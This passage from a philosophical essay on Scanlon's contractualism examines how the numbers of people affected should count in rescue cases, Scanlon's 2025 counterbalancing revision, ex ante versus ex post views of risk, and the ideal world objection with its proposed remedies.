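Nearly everyone thinks that the lifeguard should go to the five. But each of the five can object only that he will drown, and the lone swimmer can make the same objection to being left. If the five may not combine their objections, neither side has the stronger one. The lifeguard might then have to toss a coin, because only a coin toss gives everyone an even chance of rescue.

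Some philosophers accept that there is a stalemate. As Scanlon describes their views, Anscombe and Taurek held that the lifeguard would wrong nobody whichever rock she chose, and Véronique Munoz-Dardé agrees but thinks she should still save the larger group because this does more good. Scanlon wanted to show that leaving the larger group would wrong somebody, and in 1998 he offered a tie-breaking argument.

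If there is one swimmer on each rock, their claims balance and the lifeguard may go to either. If another swimmer joins one of them and the lifeguard may still go to either rock, the newcomer can complain that she is being treated as though she were not there, since her life has made no difference to what the lifeguard should do. Scanlon thought this complaint broke the tie in favour of the two.

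Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that neither of the two swimmers has a sufficient reason of her own to reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save the one. Each has a reason to want to live, but the lone swimmer's reason is just as strong. Scanlon now agrees. He says that when the newcomer complains that she makes no difference, she is pointing out that a test which compares people only two at a time fails to take everyone's reasons into account. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it is not a further personal reason on top of her wish to live, so it cannot be one of the objections that the test compares.

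Breaking ties would not have covered cases in which the objections are slightly unequal anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, suggested by Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people each suffer it for a hundred years less a day. The one person has a slightly stronger objection than any of the million, since a day of agony is serious. Scanlon had allowed in 1998 that numbers might count when the harms on each side are close in size, but he had no obvious way to explain why under the restriction.

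### Parfit's advice

Parfit advised Scanlon to drop the restriction. He thought the utilitarian's mistake was to ignore how benefits and burdens are distributed between people, not to count how many people receive them, as Scanlon supposed. He argued for this with two cases about a young man called Jack.

In the first, Jack will live to 70 if his doctors treat him and die at 30 if they don't. They could instead extend the lives of a group of other people from 70 years to 75. Under the restriction, the doctors should treat Jack, because his forty extra years matter more than anyone else's five. Parfit finds this too extreme if the group is very large, but plausible if it has twenty members or even somewhat more.

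In the second case, everyone will die at 30 unless the doctors act. They can either let Jack live to 70 while the others die at 30, or let everyone, including Jack, live to 35. Jack still has more at stake than anyone else, so the restriction favours him even if there are a million others. Parfit says this is clearly false. He would prefer the second treatment with as few as seven others, and perhaps fewer. Seven people who gain five years each gain thirty-five years between them, which is as many as Jack loses, and the years are more fairly shared.

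Parfit concludes that if Jack has a strong claim in the first case, it is because he would otherwise be so much worse off than the others, which is no longer true in the second. Parfit wanted Scanlon to give more weight to the idea that the worse off people are, the stronger their grounds for rejecting a principle. He also wanted Scanlon to let the members of a group appeal to the total benefit they would receive together.

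The second case is hard to answer, but Parfit's replacement for the restriction does not obviously protect Jones. If Jones's misery makes his claim count ten times as much, it will take ten times as many viewers to outweigh it, and a World Cup final might have that many. To rule this out, Parfit would have to give enormous priority to the badly off or say that some benefits are too small to count.

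### Scanlon's 2025 revision

In his 2025 draft, Scanlon gives a different response. He used to think the rock cases were a problem because contractualism's answer conflicted with common sense. He now thinks the problem is worse, because that answer also conflicts with contractualism itself. Moral principles are supposed to be justifiable when everyone's reasons are taken into account, and a principle that lets the lifeguard ignore four of the five swimmers does not meet that standard.

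He blames what he calls the strictly bilateral interpretation of reasonable rejection, under which we weigh one person's objection against only the strongest reason on the other side, and he gives it up. He still holds that an act is wrong only if some individual has a sufficient personal reason to reject any principle permitting it, so he regards the change as consistent with the individualist restriction, properly understood.

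His argument begins with the ordinary fact that one person's reasons can add up. A father wants to stay at work to revise a paper, but his wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to listen to her music practice. He might have sufficient reason to stay at work if only one of them wanted him at home, but not when both do. The two reasons add up because the same person has to consider both, so we do not need to imagine a combined wife and daughter whose disappointment is twice as great.

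Now suppose that Anna is alone on one rock and Ben and Carla are on the other. The lifeguard may not save Ben and Carla if Anna can reasonably reject a principle that permits it. Anna's reason for rejecting it is that she will drown. But contractualism requires her to consider other people's reasons too. Ben's and Carla's wishes to live are each a reason for her not to reject the principle, and they add up for her as the family's wishes did for the father.

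To show that they add up to enough, Scanlon borrows an idea from Frances Kamm and Rahul Kumar. Equivalent reasons counterbalance each other. Both remain reasons, but neither can settle the matter while the other opposes it. Anna's reason and Ben's counterbalance each other, which leaves Carla's reason unopposed. Anna therefore cannot reasonably reject the principle, and the lifeguard may save Ben and Carla.

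It is harder to show that the lifeguard must save the larger group. In Scanlon's example, A, B and C are on one rock and W, X, Y and Z are on the other. Saving A, B and C is wrong only if somebody in the larger group can reasonably reject a principle that permits it. W's reason for rejecting it is that he will drown. But A, B and C have reasons on the other side, because they will drown if the lifeguard goes to W's rock. W's reason balances A's, but B's and C's remain, so it seems that W must give way. The deaths of X, Y and Z don't strengthen his case, because they are not part of his life and so give him no further personal reason to reject the principle.

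Scanlon's solution is to reconsider the effects of rejecting the principle. If W rejects it, A, B and C will drown, but X, Y and Z will live. We therefore have to count the reasons of X, Y and Z as well, and they counterbalance those of A, B and C. Nothing then opposes W's own reason to live, so that reason is sufficient for rejecting the principle. X, Y and Z can each argue in the same way, and if the lifeguard saves the smaller group she wrongs all four of them.

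The method also gives the right answer when the groups are equal in size. If Z swims ashore, the reasons of X and Y can counterbalance those of A and B, but C's reason is left over and counterbalances W's. W then has no sufficient reason to reject a principle that permits saving A, B and C, so the lifeguard may go to either rock.

Scanlon acknowledges that this may seem a convoluted way to reach an obvious conclusion, but replies that the lifeguard doesn't have to work through the argument. Under the principle that survives, she only has to count the people on each rock and save the greater number. The longer argument explains why each person in the larger group could complain if she did otherwise. It also fits the thought that the presence of others doesn't strengthen W's objection to drowning, but only reduces what is lost by accepting it.

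Scanlon admits that his view leads to a surprising asymmetry. Reasons against rejecting a principle add up, because the person considering rejection has to take account of them all, but reasons for rejecting it do not, because each belongs to a different person.

It is unclear how much difference the asymmetry makes. Suppose that ten cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death, and that we can save either one man's life or eleven people from paraplegia. One of the eleven considers rejecting a principle that permits us to save the man. Her own reason is much weaker than his. But if we may treat the other ten as Scanlon treats X, Y and Z, their paraplegia counterbalances the man's death, and hers is then sufficient for rejecting the principle. Adding up all eleven objections would have given the same verdict. The asymmetry still matters for explaining who has a complaint and what it is about,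 but a critic may wonder whether it ever changes what we ought to do.

### Which reasons count, and for how much?

The ratio of ten cases of paraplegia to one death was arbitrary. Scanlon's argument about the rocks works because everyone there stands to lose the same thing. To extend it to unequal harms, we need to know how many lesser harms counterbalance a greater one, and he says he knows of no satisfactory general account of this. Other moral theories have the same difficulty. Scanlon needs somewhat less than a utilitarian, who has to put all happiness on a single scale. Scanlon only has to judge whether a given reason is sufficient in the face of certain others. He also worries that these may be moral judgements that contractualism does not itself supply.

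Letting numbers count again also reopens the question of whether Jones should be saved. If reasons against rejecting a principle add up, the viewers' reasons may eventually outweigh his. Scanlon answers that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and he now reads the Transmitter Room as a case about relevance.

He points out that the viewers have more at stake than their enjoyment. The television company has led them to expect an uninterrupted match, and they may have planned their evening around it or paid for it. So the case resembles a promise that someone can keep only by neglecting a person in serious need. Jones's pain is clearly sufficient reason to disappoint the viewers. The company therefore has no obligation to them to keep broadcasting, so there is nothing to add up, however many viewers there are.

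The same company has to shut down the transmitter now and then for maintenance. This does not cancel its obligations to the viewers, so it should consider how many of them are watching and do the work when few are. The viewers' enjoyment is no more intense in this case than in the earlier one, so a benefit's relevance cannot depend only on its size. It also depends on what we are deciding and how the people are related.

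Scanlon then supposes that the company gave no assurance. If even viewers who had been promised the match could not insist on seeing it while Jones suffered, people who would merely enjoy it can hardly insist on it. He concludes that we do not owe it to them to consider their momentary enjoyment when someone is in great pain.

This is persuasive about Jones, but Scanlon calls the question of relevance "broadly speaking a moral question" and concedes that this weakens the explanatory power of a theory meant to derive moral conclusions from people's reasons. He thinks contractualism can itself answer the question in the Transmitter Room, where we can ask which exceptions a principle about assurances must contain, but that it may not be able to do so more generally. Between missing a football match and losing one's life there are headaches, broken fingers and lost limbs. Without a general account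 of relevance, we have to judge each of these separately, and the theory gives us little with which to persuade someone who disagrees about broken fingers.

### How close is this to utilitarianism?

Scanlon accepts that making numbers count narrows the difference between his view and utilitarianism. Both views now have the same implications for what the lifeguard should do in the rock cases. The revised view may also lead to Parfit's conclusion about Jack. If a gain of five years is relevant when somebody else stands to gain forty, then a million such gains can surely counterbalance Jack's, and Scanlon can say so without letting the million people object as a group.

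Scanlon and utilitarians still disagree about Jones. A utilitarian could decide to ignore small pleasures when someone is in agony, but Scanlon thinks the aim of maximising happiness does nothing to justify this. They also disagree about why the lifeguard should save the four. A utilitarian thinks that she should produce the most good, wherever it occurs, and that the balancing of some people's reasons against others' is only a side effect. Scanlon thinks her choice can be justified to A, B and C because of this balancing. We can tell each of them that we gave his life the same importance as anyone else's, and that he could not have saved it by rejecting the principle without an even greater loss to others.

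Scanlon may have conceded more about how much we have to sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2011 he replied to Parfit that contractualism would become much more demanding without its restrictions. But once the reasons of many people can add up against one person's objection, an affluent person who rejects a demanding principle of aid has to consider everyone it would help, not only the neediest. Scanlon has kept the restriction in name, but it now protects her less.

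### When nobody knows who will be harmed

The lifeguard knows who will drown if she goes to the other rock, but we rarely know in advance whom a choice will harm. If a city permits driving, we can be sure that some careful driver will eventually kill a pedestrian, but we don't know which pedestrian. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pedestrian is Bob, who has benefited from cars all his life and is killed while walking his dog. Can Bob reasonably reject a principle that permits driving?

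Ex ante contractualists judge a principle by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. Bob had a tiny chance of being run over and a near certainty of convenient travel and well-stocked shops, so he has little to object to. Ex post contractualists judge a principle by how people actually end up. Bob was killed, which is worse than any inconvenience a ban would have caused, so it seems he can reject the principle. Since almost every useful activity will eventually kill somebody, ex post contractualists risk having to forbid them all.

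In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) illustrates the dispute with Johann Frick's example of two vaccines. Under the first, every child ends up with a paralysed leg. Under the second, one child in a thousand dies. If a paralysed leg counts as a loss of 50 and death as a loss of 1,000, each child's expected loss beforehand is 50 under the first vaccine and 1 under the second, so an ex ante contractualist chooses the second. Afterwards, the worst-off child has lost 50 under the first and 1,000 under the second, so an ex post contractualist who compares people two at a time has to choose the first.

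Scanlon's revision may help the ex post contractualist avoid this unwelcome result. With the second vaccine, about 999 children escape paralysis for each one who dies. If a paralysed leg is relevant when others face death, and if 999 paralysed legs are more than enough to counterbalance one death (on the figures above, twenty would be enough), then we may choose the second vaccine even if we judge by how the children end up. So part of the trouble with the ex post view came from the strictly bilateral interpretation.

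The main argument for the ex post view starts from a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to step on it. Only you can remove it, but you are weak and will catch pneumonia if you go out. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. If we discount the injury by each labourer's 1 per cent chance of suffering it, each has an objection only a tenth as strong as yours, and you may stay inside. Reibetanz Moreau argues that because we know somebody will suffer the full injury, our not knowing who it will be is no reason to give that person's objection only a hundredth of its strength.

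Frick replies by imagining a child, Clara, who chooses between the two vaccines for herself. She would be sensible to take the second, and if she were unlucky she would have no complaint. Frick asks why a child in the group should have one. The ex post contractualist answers that in the group some child was certain to die. But this was certain only because, had this child lived, another would probably have died instead, and Frick thinks that appealing to that other child's death combines different people's losses after all.

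Ex ante contractualists also have to explain why we may not experiment on a few people chosen by lot, even when the medical benefits would improve everyone's prospects before the draw. Suikkanen reports that Frick answers with a decomposition test. If a policy involves several voluntary acts, we must be able to justify each act to everyone at the time we do it. When doctors begin experimenting on an unwilling subject, they know who he is and can offer him no benefit. Two of Kamm's cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fit this test well. Many people think that a city may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills, but that it may not forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian she can see.

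However, a sharp distinction between people we can identify and people we cannot causes trouble when the numbers grow. Frick imagines a miner, Gareth, who will almost certainly die in a collapsed shaft unless we spend all our money rescuing him. We could instead make the mine safer, reducing every other miner's risk of death from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. With a hundred other miners, this would save two lives, and Frick thinks we should rescue Gareth. With a million, it would save 20,000, and rescuing Gareth seems indefensible. But each miner's risk still falls by only 2 percentage points, which is far less than Gareth stands to lose, so an ex ante contractualist has to rescue him in both cases. Frick concludes that what we owe to each person cannot be the only thing that makes acts right, and that we must also consider people's well-being more generally.

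Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. He judges by how people end up, but lets them object both to the harm they suffered and to the risk they faced. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can complain about the risk whether or not the gun fires. With the vaccines, a child whose leg is paralysed can object to the paralysis and to having been certain to suffer it, while a child who dies can object to her death and to having faced a very small risk of it. Suikkanen thinks the paralysed child's two objections can together be stronger than those of the child who dies.

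The claims of many can outweigh the claim of one, but only if risk counts for a great deal. On the figures used above, the objection to a risk would have to be about twenty times as strong as the expected loss, which would make it far worse for a child to have faced the risk of paralysis than to be paralysed. Suikkanen can answer that a general principle applies to many situations, so the risks build up over a lifetime. But he also says that by adjusting the strength of these objections, we can find a version of his view that matches whatever verdicts we think are right. This protects the view from counterexamples, but it also means we have to know the verdicts before we can choose the version.

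The debate is still open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon had moved away from the ex post view by 2013, and most contractualists now hold an ex ante view or a mixture. Korbinian Rüger argues against this trend in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) because the ex ante view has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept. One of them, as Suikkanen reports it, is that the view gives too much weight to whether we can tell which children are doomed. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Bastian Steuwer proposes discounting objections by objective risk rather than by our ignorance. This could help with the mine. If one labourer's route already leads over it, chance may play no further part in what happens to him, and his risk looks like 1 per cent only because of our ignorance.

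Zemeska (2025) defends an ex post view that gives priority to definite standpoints, because only actual persons can provide the kind of reasons contractualists are looking for. Two policies with the same expected number of deaths may then differ in how far we can justify them, which would give us a principled reason to favour someone like Gareth over people who are so far only a statistic. We would still have to decide at what number of statistical deaths to stop digging.

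Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the choice between the views also affects what we owe to people who suffer severe harm from useful but risky activities, and he criticises the ex ante view on this point. If Bob's good prospects were enough to justify driving to him, an ex ante contractualist needs some further reason to say that the city owes his family anything.

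## What if other people do not accept the principles?

When we apply Scanlon's test to a principle, we always imagine that people generally accept it. To decide whether Bob can reject a principle that permits careful driving, for example, we imagine a city in which nearly everybody accepts it, although real cities also contain people who drive drunk. If other people do not in fact accept a principle, living by it on your own can be pointless or even harmful. Several critics argue that contractualism would require you to do so anyway.

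### Accepting a principle and complying with it

In *Contractualism and the Counter-Culture Challenge*, Suikkanen (2017) describes a world in which everyone accepts a principle against lying. They think lying is wrong and are inclined not to do it. They tend to blame people who lie, and they feel guilty if they lie themselves. On Scanlon's understanding of principles, they also think that a statement's being false is normally a sufficient reason not to make it.

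Complying with the principle only means not lying. Someone who accepts it may still lie to get out of a dinner party and feel bad about it all week. A salesman who sees nothing wrong with lying may still never lie, because his employer records his calls. Podgorski points out in *Wouldn't it be Nice?* that neither acceptance nor compliance guarantees the other.

Scanlon's test concerns acceptance, partly because people want security, and the salesman's customers cannot count on his honesty once the recording stops. Asking what would happen if everyone accepted a principle also gives more sensible results than asking what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way. Scanlon's example is driving through Harvard Square at five o'clock every Wednesday morning. If everyone did this, there would be an enormous traffic jam, but driving there at that time is obviously permissible. Everyone could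 accept a principle that allows people to drive there whenever they feel like it without causing a jam, because hardly anyone feels like it at that hour.

It is less clear how many people have to accept a principle. In *Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism and Scanlon's Contractualism*, Suikkanen says he has always taken Scanlon to mean absolutely everyone, though he allows that he may have misread Scanlon.

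### The ideal world objection

If everyone accepted a principle forbidding all violence, the world would be peaceful. But some people are violent, and anyone who lived by this principle would have to stand by while a murderer killed a child. This is an example of the ideal world objection, which Parfit raised against rule consequentialism, the family of theories that includes rule utilitarianism.

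A rule against violence can include an exception, such as "unless someone else is violent first", but it is harder to decide what people should do when the exception applies. As Podgorski reports, Parfit considered a rule that tells people never to use violence unless someone else has done so, in which case they should kill as many people as they can. If everyone complied, nobody would be violent first, so nobody would be killed. If we consider only perfect compliance, then, this rule does as well as one that permits self-defence.

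Salomon applies the objection to contractualism using an imaginary place called Vindictive World. If people there generally accepted the principle that anyone who isn't poor should give to poverty relief, global poverty would end. But they don't accept it, and the charities are short of money. The people who run the charities are so bitter about this that they do more harm than good with whatever they receive. Should a comfortable resident donate to them?

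If we imagine that everyone accepts the principle of giving, poverty ends, but if we imagine that everyone accepts a principle that lets comfortable people keep their money, it continues. The poor have a very strong objection to the second principle, while comfortable people can object to the first only because it costs them a little money. The poor could therefore reasonably reject any principle that permits the resident not to give, so she must send money to people who will do harm with it, which is absurd. The story is far-fetched, but Salomon thinks one possible case is enough because contractualism, if true at all, must be true in every possible world.

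A contractualist might again add an exception, so that people should give if giving is customary and should not give otherwise. This would spare the resident from making a harmful donation, but Salomon argues that the poor could reasonably reject the revised principle. If everyone in Vindictive World adopted it tomorrow, nobody would have to give, because giving is not customary there. The custom would never start, and the poor would remain poor. If everyone adopted the original principle instead, poverty would end. The poor have much more at stake in this choice than comfortable people, who only want to avoid wasting their money.

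Salomon also does not think the resident can appeal to a separate principle of avoiding disaster. That principle has a rival, which requires people to avoid disaster except when they would cause it by giving to poverty relief. If everyone accepted the rival principle, they would give, and the charities would behave well.

Salomon is right about the exception he considers, but that exception is a poor one because it allows people to do nothing. Suppose a principle instead required people to give where giving is customary, and elsewhere to keep their money but help make giving customary. If everyone adopted this principle tomorrow, the custom would probably start quite soon. The poor would have little to complain about, and the resident would get sensible advice.

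However, this works only if we imagine people adopting the principle in the world as it is now. If we instead imagine a world where people have accepted it for generations, giving is already customary, so the instruction for places without the custom never applies. We could replace that instruction with a monstrous one, as Parfit did, and the imagined world would be just as good. Scanlon's formula does not specify which of these worlds we should imagine.

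### Imagining a less perfect world

Rule consequentialists have tried to meet the objection by assuming that not everyone accepts the moral code. Brad Hooker, whose *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) is the best-known defence of the theory, judges moral codes by what we could expect to happen if 90 per cent of each new generation accepted them. Suikkanen explains that Hooker chose a figure below 100 per cent because some people cannot take in a moral code, and because we need rules for dealing with malicious or mistaken people. Parfit's murderous rule would have terrible results under Hooker's assumption, since the other 10 per cent would include some violent people and everyone else would respond with a massacre.

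Suikkanen thinks contractualists should also imagine cases where some people don't accept the principles. Most of us believe we should not use threats or deception to change someone's mind about the morality of cloning. If everyone accepted the same principles, there would be no such disagreements, and a rule about how to handle them would only give people more to learn. A test that assumes full acceptance would therefore fail to explain why we have this duty.

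Hooker and Scanlon still evaluate their imagined worlds differently. Hooker adds up the benefits and burdens to different people, though he can give extra weight to the worst off, while a contractualist compares individuals' objections. Hooker also compares whole moral codes, whereas Scanlon considers one principle at a time and holds the others fixed. Suikkanen agrees with Hooker about comparing whole codes, but notes that contractualists could do this too.

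Once we imagine that some people reject a principle, we need to know who they are. Podgorski gives the example of a rule that the wealthiest tenth of people should give half their income to charity. If 90 per cent of people accept it, its effects depend on whether the remaining 10 per cent are the richest or the poorest. We also need to know how these people behave. Suikkanen takes this problem from Holly Smith and illustrates it with two groups. The Lazies never want to do anything, and the Crazies want to cause as much chaos as possible. A principle that permits people to buy guns is harmless if the people who reject our morality are Lazies, but disastrous if they are Crazies.

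Suikkanen proposes that the people who reject our principles in the imagined world should have the same mix of outlooks as those who reject conventional morality in the actual world. This is a sensible way to avoid an arbitrary choice. He accepts the implication that the right principle about guns could vary between times and places.

But the resident of Vindictive World would still get the wrong advice. If 90 per cent of people accepted the principle of giving, the charities would presumably have plenty of money and do good with it, so she would still have to donate. Podgorski thinks Hooker and others have misdiagnosed the problem. In his view, the problem comes from judging what a person should do by looking at worlds that differ from ours in more than what is up to that person, whether or not those worlds are perfect.

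He shows this with imaginary devices called utility landmines. One will produce wonderful things forever if everyone does a jumping jack at noon each day. Another will destroy the universe if anyone does a jumping jack at noon when not everyone follows this rule. Since most people are not doing jumping jacks, you should not do one. But if we judge the rule by a world in which everyone follows it, the rule is excellent and you should follow it. Imagining 90 per cent acceptance doesn't help, because we can redesign the devices to respond to that figure. According to Rumbold (2024), in *The ideal worlds objection*, the theories that face this problem include Scanlon's contractualism and Kant's test of whether a maxim could be a universal law of nature.

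### Holding other people's conduct fixed

If Podgorski is right, contractualists should judge what a person does while holding everyone else's conduct fixed. The simplest way to do this is to adopt act contractualism, which Sheinman (2011) considers as an alternative to Scanlon's view in *Act and Principle Contractualism*. He argues that if what matters is that nobody could reasonably reject what we do, we can achieve this directly by acting in such ways. Some philosophers think act contractualism is misconceived. Bourguignon replies in *On the possibility of act contractualism* that Scanlon's theory is similar enough in structure to rule consequentialism that we can formulate an act version of it.

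Act contractualism gives the right answer in Vindictive World, since the people the donation would harm have a strong objection to it. But Salomon thinks it is far too demanding. It cannot allow even Kumar's occasional trip to the cinema, because giving up one film does not take away anyone's control over their life.

Act contractualism can also be too lenient. In another of Salomon's examples, he fails to turn up for coffee with a friend because he would rather hear a philosophy talk. The friend meant to work in the café anyway and is not hurt. Salomon has more to gain from the talk than his friend has to lose, so act contractualism permits him to go, but standing his friend up still seems wrong.

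Salomon's alternative is maxim contractualism. A maxim is a policy on which a person acts, and an act is wrong on this view if someone could reasonably reject every maxim that would allow it. To test a maxim, we imagine the person following it over time while everyone else behaves as they actually do. A policy of giving to the vindictive charities would do harm year after year. A person who always gave up whatever would benefit somebody else more would be unable to make plans, so the occasional film is permissible. If Salomon stood up his friend whenever it seemed harmless, the friend would come to feel that he didn't matter.

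Salomon still wants moral rules that apply to everybody, but he derives them at the end. If it is wrong for one person to break a promise, it is wrong for any relevantly similar person in similar circumstances.

Salomon considers whether his view has its own ideal world problem, in which the uncooperative person is one's future self rather than a neighbour. Suppose a doctor can cure a patient's bad headache today with a drug that will kill him unless she gives him a second drug tomorrow. Giving both drugs would be an excellent policy if she stuck to it, but she knows she will be too lazy to give the second. Salomon replies that maxim contractualists can either take her laziness into account or ignore it, since philosophers already disagree about such cases. This reply is fair, but it shows that the boundary of "what is up to us" is less clear than it sounds.

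Littering is a harder case. If nobody else litters, one person's policy of littering will hardly change how the streets look, so it is difficult to see who could reject the policy. Salomon answers that the policy is unfair to other people, because the litterer enjoys clean streets without helping to keep them clean.

Salein (2025), in *Leaving Principle Contractualism Behind?*, imagines a town where the wind carries all the litter from the fortunate neighbourhoods into poorer ones. People in the fortunate neighbourhoods have clean streets whether or not anyone litters, so they don't benefit from the custom against littering. Littering there still seems wrong. But one person's litter makes too little difference for anyone in the poorer neighbourhoods to reject that person's maxim, and Salomon can no longer say that the litterer benefits from other people's efforts.

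Salomon could look for a broader idea of unfairness, but Salein doubts that it would help. Suppose your colleagues are investing in a friend's new business. If they are doing it out of friendship and he is your friend too, it may be unfair of you not to contribute. If they are only hoping for a profit, you owe them nothing, because they would invest even if they were free not to. Salein concludes that you treat others unfairly when you do something that your commitments would not let you allow them to do. But a maxim covers only your own conduct, not what others may do, so nobody can object that it allows you more than them.

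This seems to me a serious problem for maxim contractualism, and Salomon's last step makes it worse. If one resident may litter while the streets are clean, so may every other resident in the same circumstances. Salein mentions real cases with a similar structure, such as consumers whose purchases together encourage harmful production elsewhere in the world.

Murphy, in *Nonlegislative Justification*, wants to keep general principles but objects to treating morality as imaginary legislation. Legislators can consider the effects of a law because people will mostly obey it, but moral philosophers have no reason to assume that anyone will adopt their principles. Murphy thinks that when I have to justify my treatment of you, we should compare my reasons for acting with your reasons for objecting. It seems irrelevant what would happen if billions of people adopted my principle, or whether it is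 simple enough for them to learn. Murphy therefore looks for principles "for cases like this in circumstances like these", such as the principle that if I invite you to rely on my plans and you do, I must try to prevent you from losing by it.

Salomon replies that this principle sets a precedent for everyone, so we have to consider what would happen if everyone adopted it. He borrows Gideon Rosen's story about a gremlin that will destroy the world if people ever agree on a moral principle. On Salomon's reading, Murphy has to reject the principle about reliance in the gremlin's world, although letting people down would plainly still be wrong there.

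Murphy has a good answer to this. A principle can apply to everybody even if hardly anyone believes it, and the gremlin responds only to what people believe. Salein's windy town is more difficult for Murphy, because if the circumstances include everyone else's good behaviour, dropping one more sweet wrapper does nobody any noticeable harm.

### Why Scanlon's view does not collapse into judging single acts

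Act contractualism would be hard to avoid if principles were only a means of getting people to do the acts with the best effects. Scanlon denies that they are only this, because general acceptance of a principle also gives people security, as it does with promising.

Rule consequentialism avoids collapsing into act consequentialism because its rules sometimes require an act that does not have the best consequences. Podgorski explains that when everyone follows the ideal rules, each person may well also be doing the act with the best consequences. The rules require a different act when other people do not follow them, and obeying them can then be disastrous.

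A critic might suspect the same of Scanlon. If all my neighbours walk into your house as they please, my staying out will not make you secure. But Scanlon says that your reason for wanting a particular person to accept principles against violence and lying doesn't depend on how many others accept them. This is plausible, since someone surrounded by liars has as much reason as ever to want an honest friend. Other kinds of security depend much more on what people in general do.

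### Conventions

Scanlon now thinks this difference matters more than he had realised. We object to being killed, injured or misled whether or not people accept principles against these things. He compares the difference to the legal distinction between acts that are wrong in themselves (*malum in se*) and acts that are wrong because a rule forbids them (*malum prohibitum*).

Privacy depends partly on convention. Everyone has reason to want some parts of their life hidden from others, whatever the local customs. But we need conventions to define which parts these are and what other people must not look at, and more than one set of conventions would be reasonable. Once a reasonable convention protects your messages, a person who secretly reads them wrongs you by violating it, even if nothing else bad happens to you as a result.

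Scanlon explains this with his Principle of Established Practices. Suppose people need some practice to avoid a result that each has strong reason not to want. If such a practice is widely accepted, and is neither unfair nor unnecessarily burdensome, then violating it is wrong. Each person has reason to reject a principle that permits violations, because they need the practice, and nobody has a strong enough reason to favor such a principle if the practice's burdens are fair.

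He also uses the principle to correct his earlier account of pollution. He had thought that one person's emissions, though trivial in their effect, are wrong simply because many such effects build up in each victim's life. He now thinks this build-up explains why we need a norm against polluting, and that polluters act wrongly because they violate that norm.

This helps to explain when "What if everybody did that?" is a good objection. The objection assumes that most people refrain from doing something because they can see what would happen if they all did it. People avoid littering for this reason. But people who stay away from Harvard Square at five in the morning aren't trying to prevent a traffic jam, so someone who drives through at that hour isn't taking advantage of them.

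Sometimes people need a norm but have not established one. Suppose several factories share a river and could keep it clean in different ways, such as by treating their waste or taking turns to discharge it. If no scheme is in force, Scanlon thinks a manager who quietly follows one does no more good than a manager who does nothing. She has to make some effort to get a scheme established, such as saying publicly that the factories need one and showing that she is willing to comply. Complying in secret is not enough even when there is only one obvious solution.

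Scanlon compares her duty to what Kant called an imperfect duty, which requires people to do something towards an end without specifying exactly what. He does not claim that contractualism tells her which scheme to choose or how much trouble she must take. He suggests that it is wrong, at the very least, to give no weight to the reasons for getting a needed norm accepted. This modest requirement still rules out the excuse that nobody else was doing anything.

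### How much of the objection does this answer?

Scanlon's account of conventions has sensible implications for the comfortable resident of Vindictive World. She violates no established practice by keeping her money, because there is no practice of giving there. The duty to rescue people does not require her to give either, because it applies when a sacrifice would spare someone a terrible fate, and her donation would not. But if a custom of giving would end poverty, she must help to start one. She could announce that she will give once enough others agree to, or try to get the charities better managed. Scanlon similarly says of international aid that complying and not complying are not the only alternatives.

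Scanlon can also explain most cases of littering. Salein's windy town is awkward for him because the Principle of Established Practices, as worded, covers results that each of us has strong reason not to want. People in the fortunate neighbourhoods have no such reason, since the litter never reaches them. But he could easily amend the principle to cover results that only some of us have strong reason not to want. People in the poorer neighbourhoods would have a serious objection to a principle that let other people's rubbish pile up around them, and using a bin takes very little effort.

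Pacifism requires a different answer because violence is not wrong merely by convention. Scanlon's focus on acceptance rather than compliance helps here. Even people who sincerely accept a principle against violence will sometimes lose their tempers and attack someone, and the victim can object to a principle that forbids self-defence. Bystanders can object to one that tells the victim to kill as many people as possible. Podgorski doubts that switching to acceptance solves the problem for rule consequentialists, since violence would be so rare that the simplicity of pacifism might outweigh the harm. This worry is less serious for a contractualist who judges principles by how people's lives turn out, because an attack is just as bad for its victim when attacks are rare. An ex ante contractualist is more vulnerable to it, since they discount the victim's objection by the small chance of being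 attacked.

Scanlon's account of conventions cannot deal with the gremlin, because we would have to assess the Principle of Established Practices itself by imagining that people generally accept it, and we can always invent a gremlin that destroys the world if they do. In *Solving the ideal worlds problem*, Perl (2021) defends a solution for theories that base morality on patterns of group behaviour, which he takes to include contractualism. Salein thinks contractualists should pay more attention to such proposals before they give up on general principles.

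Scanlon could instead follow Murphy and stop imagining general acceptance when he considers wrongs such as killing and lying, since he already says that our objections to these do not depend on what others accept. But he could not easily make the same change everywhere. His argument that White would gain little from a right to Grey's organ assumes that other people also accept the principle and will claim the organ in turn. If nobody else accepted it, White could keep the organ for all thirty years.

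## Why accept the principles, and does reasonable rejection explain anything?

Suppose a friend lent you two hundred pounds last year and has since forgotten about it. He is well off and will never miss the money. You promised to pay it back, nobody else needs your help, and you can see that it would be wrong to keep it. You might still wonder why that should stop you. Scanlon calls this the question of acceptance.

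### Anscombe, Bentham and Prichard

Anscombe thought that people who no longer believe in God have no good answer to the question of why they should accept moral principles. In her view, if they still talk about their moral obligations, they are like someone who obeys summonses from a court that closed years ago. Scanlon takes her to mean that God's authority would explain why we should let moral requirements govern us, and that without it we have no reason to treat them as authoritative.

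Bentham thought that everyone except the utilitarian was in this position. Scanlon reads his remark that moral words have no meaning outside utilitarianism as the claim that only utilitarianism gives us a convincing reason to care whether an act is wrong. The remark is hard to believe if it is about language, since people who have never heard of utility argue about right and wrong and understand each other. As a claim about reasons it is more plausible, because we can all see the point of making people happier. But you would probably get more happiness out of the two hundred pounds than your friend would, so a utilitarian has to look elsewhere for your reason to repay him, perhaps to what would happen to lending if borrowers kept the money.

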